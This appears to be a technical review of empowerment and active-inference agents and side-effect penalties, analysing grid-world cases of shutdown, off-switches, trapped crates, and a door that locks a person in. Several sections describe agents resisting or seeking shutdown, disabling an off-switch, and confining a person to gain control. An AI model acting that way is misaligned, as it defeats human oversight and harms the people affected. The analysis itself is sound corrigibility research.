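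In the room with the pushable box, if the agent can also stand still and its horizon is long enough, its empowerment is 5.91 bits before any push, 5.55 after it pushes the box to the right and 3.32 after it pushes the box into the corner. Both pushes lower its empowerment, so the agent avoids the harmless push to the right as well as the push into the corner, even though it needs the harmless one to reach the exit.

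An active inference agent whose prior covers only its own position takes the shorter route and traps the crate. Adding the crate's position to the prior doesn't help if the prior is uniform over the crate's positions, because the agent then has no preference between a crate in the corner and a crate anywhere else. The designer has to work out which positions are traps and give those a low preference.

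### Being switched off

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) studies corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or turn it off. The paper models shutdown as an action that leads to an absorbing state with zero reward forever. An empowerment agent has zero empowerment in such a state, so it resists shutdown unless its model includes someone switching it back on within its horizon. It would keep a working off-switch that only it could press, because pressing the switch is one more option, but it would never use the switch.

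A good agent should do more than tolerate being off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, and that doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains. The paper drops the ban on trying to cause the press, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown.

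An active inference agent with a single fixed preference for being off can meet Thornley's standard only at an exact tie. Below the threshold it resists shutdown, as it resists entering cell G, and above it the agent seeks shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a similar agent from earlier work, which heads for the shutdown state because its reward is zero there and negative everywhere else.

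A better prior would make the preference depend on the button. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.49 to "on, button not pressed", 0.49 to "off, button pressed", and 0.01 to each of the other two combinations. Once someone has pressed the button, the penalty per step is 0.71 nats for being off and 4.61 for staying on, so the agent shuts down. Before that, the penalty for staying on is also 0.71 nats per step, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent the pressing.

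This balance is fragile. If the agent can be in the hall or either side room while it is on, and the designer divides the 0.49 equally among the three, staying on adds 1.81 nats per step to the agent's expected free energy. With a discount factor of 0.9, getting someone to press the button lowers the total by 11 nats. The designer could restore the balance by giving each of the four states 0.245. But an agent with a real task has more to gain from staying on at some moments than at others, so no fixed preference for being off can keep the balance at every moment.

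*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves more generally that no single reward function whose discounted total the agent maximizes can satisfy all five of the paper's criteria for corrigibility across the class of problems it considers. In a deterministic, fully observed world, an active inference agent maximizes such a total, with ln P as its reward, so a better-designed prior is unlikely to solve the problem everywhere. The paper instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety rewards.

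### A door that locks someone else in

An empowerment agent may benefit from confining a person. Suppose it has four moves, each to a different cell, and a fifth action that permanently locks a person in a side room. While free, the person blocks the agent's moves half the time, leaving it where it is. If outcomes record the agent's position and the state of the door, its one-step empowerment is 1.58 bits while the person is free and 2.32 bits once they are locked in. A greedy agent therefore locks the door. The player in the pursuit game similarly gained control when a ghost became predictable.

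If the person never gets in the way, an agent that looks two or more steps ahead slightly prefers to leave the door open, because it can still choose whether to lock it. The agent's calculation doesn't include the person's loss in either case.

An active inference agent locks the door if its prior favours an empty hall strongly enough, and it has no reason to avoid this if the prior leaves the person out. To give it one, the designer would have to write an explicit preference for the person's freedom into the prior, and do the same for everyone else the agent might meet.

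The two penalties do better here, because once the door is locked, no state with the person elsewhere can be reached. But if the lock can be opened only from the hall, the agent could let the person out at any time, so every state remains reachable and the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is zero. The AUP penalty is small for the same reason, though the person inside is just as helpless as before. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a state may remain reachable while a particular person loses the power to bring it about.

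### Empowerment and attainable utility

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Alexander Turner compares empowerment with a measure he calls POWER, which is the best discounted reward the agent could get from its next step onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions. It is scaled so that a constant reward of 1 gives a POWER of 1. If rewards in the example world are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, hall H has a POWER of 0.8, the expected maximum of four draws, and cell G has 0.5, the expected value of one draw. The empowerment is 2 bits in H and 0 in G.

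Turner's main example of what empowerment misses compares two small worlds. In each, the agent goes to one of two rooms and then to one of two further rooms. In one world the first choice determines the second, while in the other the agent can choose freely both times. Empowerment is the same in both worlds at every horizon, because it depends only on where the agent can end up. But if one of the first rooms and one of the later rooms hold rewards, only the agent with two free choices can always collect both, and its POWER is higher.

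Turner also objects that empowerment may not converge as the horizon grows. For example, suppose an agent starts in a hall, can choose between two rooms on every odd step, and has to return to the hall on every even step. Its empowerment at the start is 1 bit for odd horizons and zero for even ones.

He suggests that measuring empowerment over whole paths might deal with such cases. The path-based version by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues distinguishes the two small worlds, giving 1 bit where the first choice determines the second and 2 bits where both are free.

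Turner conjectures that empowerment sets a lower bound on POWER in a deterministic world that contains an absorbing state. For independent rewards with the same distribution X in every state, the conjecture is that, for every number of steps t,

POWER(s) ≥ (1 − w) E[X] + w E[maximum of 2^k draws from X]

where k is the t-step empowerment of s, and w = (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹ is the weight of step t. The idea is that the agent can at least pick the best of the states it can reach at step t. For the hall, with γ = 0.9, the best bound is 0.53, far below the true value of 0.8. As γ approaches 1, w approaches zero and the bound falls to the average reward, which Turner proves separately is the minimum anyway.

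The thesis derives this bound from another unproved conjecture, and as worded it fails in a simple case. Suppose the agent chooses one of two rooms and then has to alternate between them forever. There is also an absorbing state that it can't reach. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the agent's POWER is 0.509, below the bound of 0.517 for t = 1, because it picks the better room first but then spends every other step in the worse one. Requiring the absorbing state to be reachable would rule out this counterexample but would not prove the conjecture.

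Turner proves a link between POWER and AUP. He defines the distance between two states as the absolute difference between the rewards the agent could attain from each, averaged over goals. The AUP penalty estimates this distance from a sample of goals. The distance is never smaller than the difference between the two states' average attainable rewards, so AUP penalizes an agent for gaining general ability as well as for losing it. In the example world with γ = 0.9, the distance from H to G is at least 2.7. The distance from H to side room A is less than 1, because the agent can step back and forth between them.

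The distance can also be large when empowerment and average attainable reward are the same on both sides. Suppose a one-way door connects two annexes with the same layout, each with an empowerment of 4 bits. An agent that goes through can no longer reach any goal in the old annex, but it can reach the corresponding goals in the new one. Its empowerment doesn't change, but AUP penalizes the move because the agent's prospects for each goal have changed.

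### Changing what an active inference agent prefers

The most direct way to make an active inference agent avoid irreversible changes is to give them a low probability in its prior. Someone then has to list those changes, such as broken vases, trapped crates and locked-in people, and side-effect penalties were meant to make such a list unnecessary.

A designer could generate the list automatically by combining the task preferences P(s) with relative reachability:

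P′(s) ∝ P(s) e^(−βd(s; b))

Taking logarithms turns this into the usual cost −ln P(s), plus βd(s; b), plus a constant that doesn't affect comparisons between plans that run forever. In a deterministic, fully observed world, the agent therefore behaves as if it had a relative reachability penalty. In the example world, G has a deviation of 0.75 and the other locations have zero. Even if the task preference for G is 0.97, any β above 6.1 keeps the agent out of G.

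The combined prior also inherits relative reachability's problems with off-switches and interference. Updating the baseline as the world changes would require a new prior at every step.

Chance adds a problem specific to active inference. Suppose the prior assigns probability 0.9 to an intact vase and 0.1 to a broken one, and the agent can do a trick once that breaks the vase 10% of the time. If an agent that scores open-loop plans considers doing the trick, its predictions match the preferred distribution at every later step, so the trick has zero risk. Keeping the vase safe has a total risk of 1.05 nats, so the agent does the trick. A recursive agent takes into account that it will soon know whether the vase has broken. It expects a total risk of 2.9 nats from the trick, so it leaves the vase alone.

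Another option is to leave the prior unchanged and add an AUP penalty with weight λ to the expected free energy. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to spend time in room A, so that entering G has a scaled penalty of 1. The agent receives this penalty once, but its preference for G counts at every step. With a task preference of 0.97, λ has to exceed 45.7 to keep the agent out of G if the discount factor is 0.9, and 457 if it is 0.99.

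Such a high weight also discourages harmless actions. With λ at 46 and a discount factor of 0.9, stepping into room B adds a penalty of 4.6 nats, because it delays a possible trip to A by one step. If B contained a cue that gave one bit (0.69 nats) of information, the agent would not go and see it. A penalty strong enough to stop the irreversible step would also suppress the curiosity that expected free energy is supposed to produce.

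### Giving an empowerment agent a goal

An agent that only maximizes empowerment may not finish a task. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore maximize mutual information only over distributions of action sequences whose expected reward reaches a chosen level. A parameter µ sets the weight of the goal. When µ is zero, the agent maximizes ordinary empowerment, and when µ is very high, it takes the best route to its goal.

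Their simulated agent loses 1 point for every step outside the goal, which is an absorbing state in most experiments. In a nine-by-nine grid, average two-step empowerment fell from 1.93 bits to nearly zero as µ rose. In a larger grid, the shortest route to the goal went through a narrow tunnel, where the agent had few options. At µ = 0.03 the agent stopped at the entrance, at 0.04 it stopped one cell inside, and at 0.17 it reached the goal from every starting point.

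The same thing happens at the door to cell G if G is the goal. With a one-step measure in nats, the agent stays in the hall forever if µ is below about 0.34 and locks itself in if µ is higher. So the designer's choice of µ decides the outcome, much as the preference p does for an active inference agent.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that stopping short makes sense if the goal may change. They tested this in 10,000 simulations by moving the goal to a random place after five to eight steps. An agent that had avoided the tunnel did no worse afterwards than one that had taken the shortest route, and perhaps slightly better. But they counted reward only from the moment the goal moved, which leaves out the reward lost to the detour, so the result is weak evidence that keeping options open makes up for that loss.

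Goal-directed empowerment makes an agent postpone commitments. When two goals were available, the agent followed a middle route that kept both within reach until it had to choose. But it did so to keep its own options. An object in its path would matter only if breaking it changed what the agent could do or sense, or changed the agent's expected reward.

### A body to maintain

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, propose combining empowerment with a homeostatic drive, which makes an agent maintain its body and avoid terminal states. They argue that an agent with a vulnerable body must work to stay alive, and that control over its surroundings helps it do so. The drive also gives the agent a reason to accept a temporary loss of options. Sleep, for example, reduces an animal's control for a few hours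 but helps it survive.

They define irreversibility by how much energy, or how many steps, it would take to undo a change. Smashing a glass jar is harder to reverse than taking off its lid, and death is infinitely irreversible. This scale is useful, but the homeostatic drive protects only the agent's own body, so a robot has no reason to spare the jar unless it needs the jar to survive.

The proposal makes the shutdown problem worse. An agent with a homeostatic drive tries to minimize its chance of entering a terminal state, which gives it a second reason to resist being switched off.

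Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that agents with the same vulnerabilities will come to care for others because they can survive better by helping each other. They acknowledge that an agent can also gain empowerment by forcing another to serve it, and that much will depend on the environment. Their paper outlines a research programme and includes no simulations, so it offers no evidence about which outcome is more likely. The argument for mutual help also seems weakest when one agent is much stronger than the others, because that agent gains less from their cooperation.

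### Maximizing other people's empowerment

An assistant could instead try to maximize a person's empowerment. It wouldn't need to know what the person wants, since more empowerment usually helps with many different goals. Salge and Polani proposed in 2017 that empowerment could replace Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Catenacci Volpi and Polani describe a related computer-game companion that acts to increase the player's empowerment, so it keeps out of the player's way and fights off threatening enemies.

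This approach handles some of the four cases well. If the person is locked in, their empowerment falls, so the assistant has a reason to open the door. If the person can sense and use the vase, breaking it also removes some of their options.

Shutdown remains difficult. Suppose the person can bring about eight outcomes with the assistant's help and four without it, and a working off-switch adds a ninth. Having the switch raises the person's empowerment from 3 to 3.17 bits, but pressing it lowers their empowerment to 2 bits. An assistant that expects the person to press the switch can therefore keep their future empowerment higher by disabling it. The door to cell G poses the same problem, because it adds to the agent's empowerment only until the agent goes through it.

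Helping one person can harm another. Yang and colleagues tested this in Disempower-Grid, a collection of grid worlds that an assistant shares with a user and a bystander. Depending on the version, the assistant can push or pull boxes next to it, or move any box. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which moves elsewhere once they reach it. The researchers trained the assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and then measured the bystander's.

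The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. Even in the same layout, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues also prove that the bystander loses overall if the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough and if the resulting losses exceed any gains the bystander makes elsewhere.

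The percentages include worlds where the bystander's loss is tiny. The baseline is an assistant that acts at random, for example by moving boxes about aimlessly, rather than one that leaves everything alone. The researchers also measure effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between a person's actual actions and the results, without maximizing over what the person could do. A bystander who behaves more predictably would therefore score lower without losing any options.

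Even so, the experiment shows that the assistant can harm a bystander without a hostile aim. An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective, but someone would have to decide whose empowerment counts and how much. That is a smaller task than listing every state worth protecting, but a mistake could leave some people out.

### Penalizing the agent's own empowerment

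The opposite approach is to reduce the agent's own empowerment. According to Turner and colleagues, Amodei and colleagues considered this in 2016 as a way to avoid side effects, reasoning that an agent with more control over the world tends to cause larger ones.

Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. This problem arises when the designer combines several moves into one action. In side room A, for example, one-step empowerment is 1 bit. If the designer adds actions that take the agent from A straight to B or G, empowerment rises to 2 bits, although the agent could already reach both in two moves. Duplicate actions don't cause this problem, since they leave channel capacity unchanged.

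Empowerment also measures how many outcomes an agent can choose between, not how much they matter. A switch that opens a dam adds no more empowerment than one that turns on a lamp, so an agent under this penalty could keep the dam switch and give up several harmless abilities.

The penalty also encourages the irreversible actions it is supposed to prevent. If the agent in the hall minimizes its empowerment, its best move is to enter G, where it has none. It also has a reason to push the crate into the corner, and to break the vase, which removes the option of breaking it later. It would accept shutdown, but it would also switch itself off before anyone asked.
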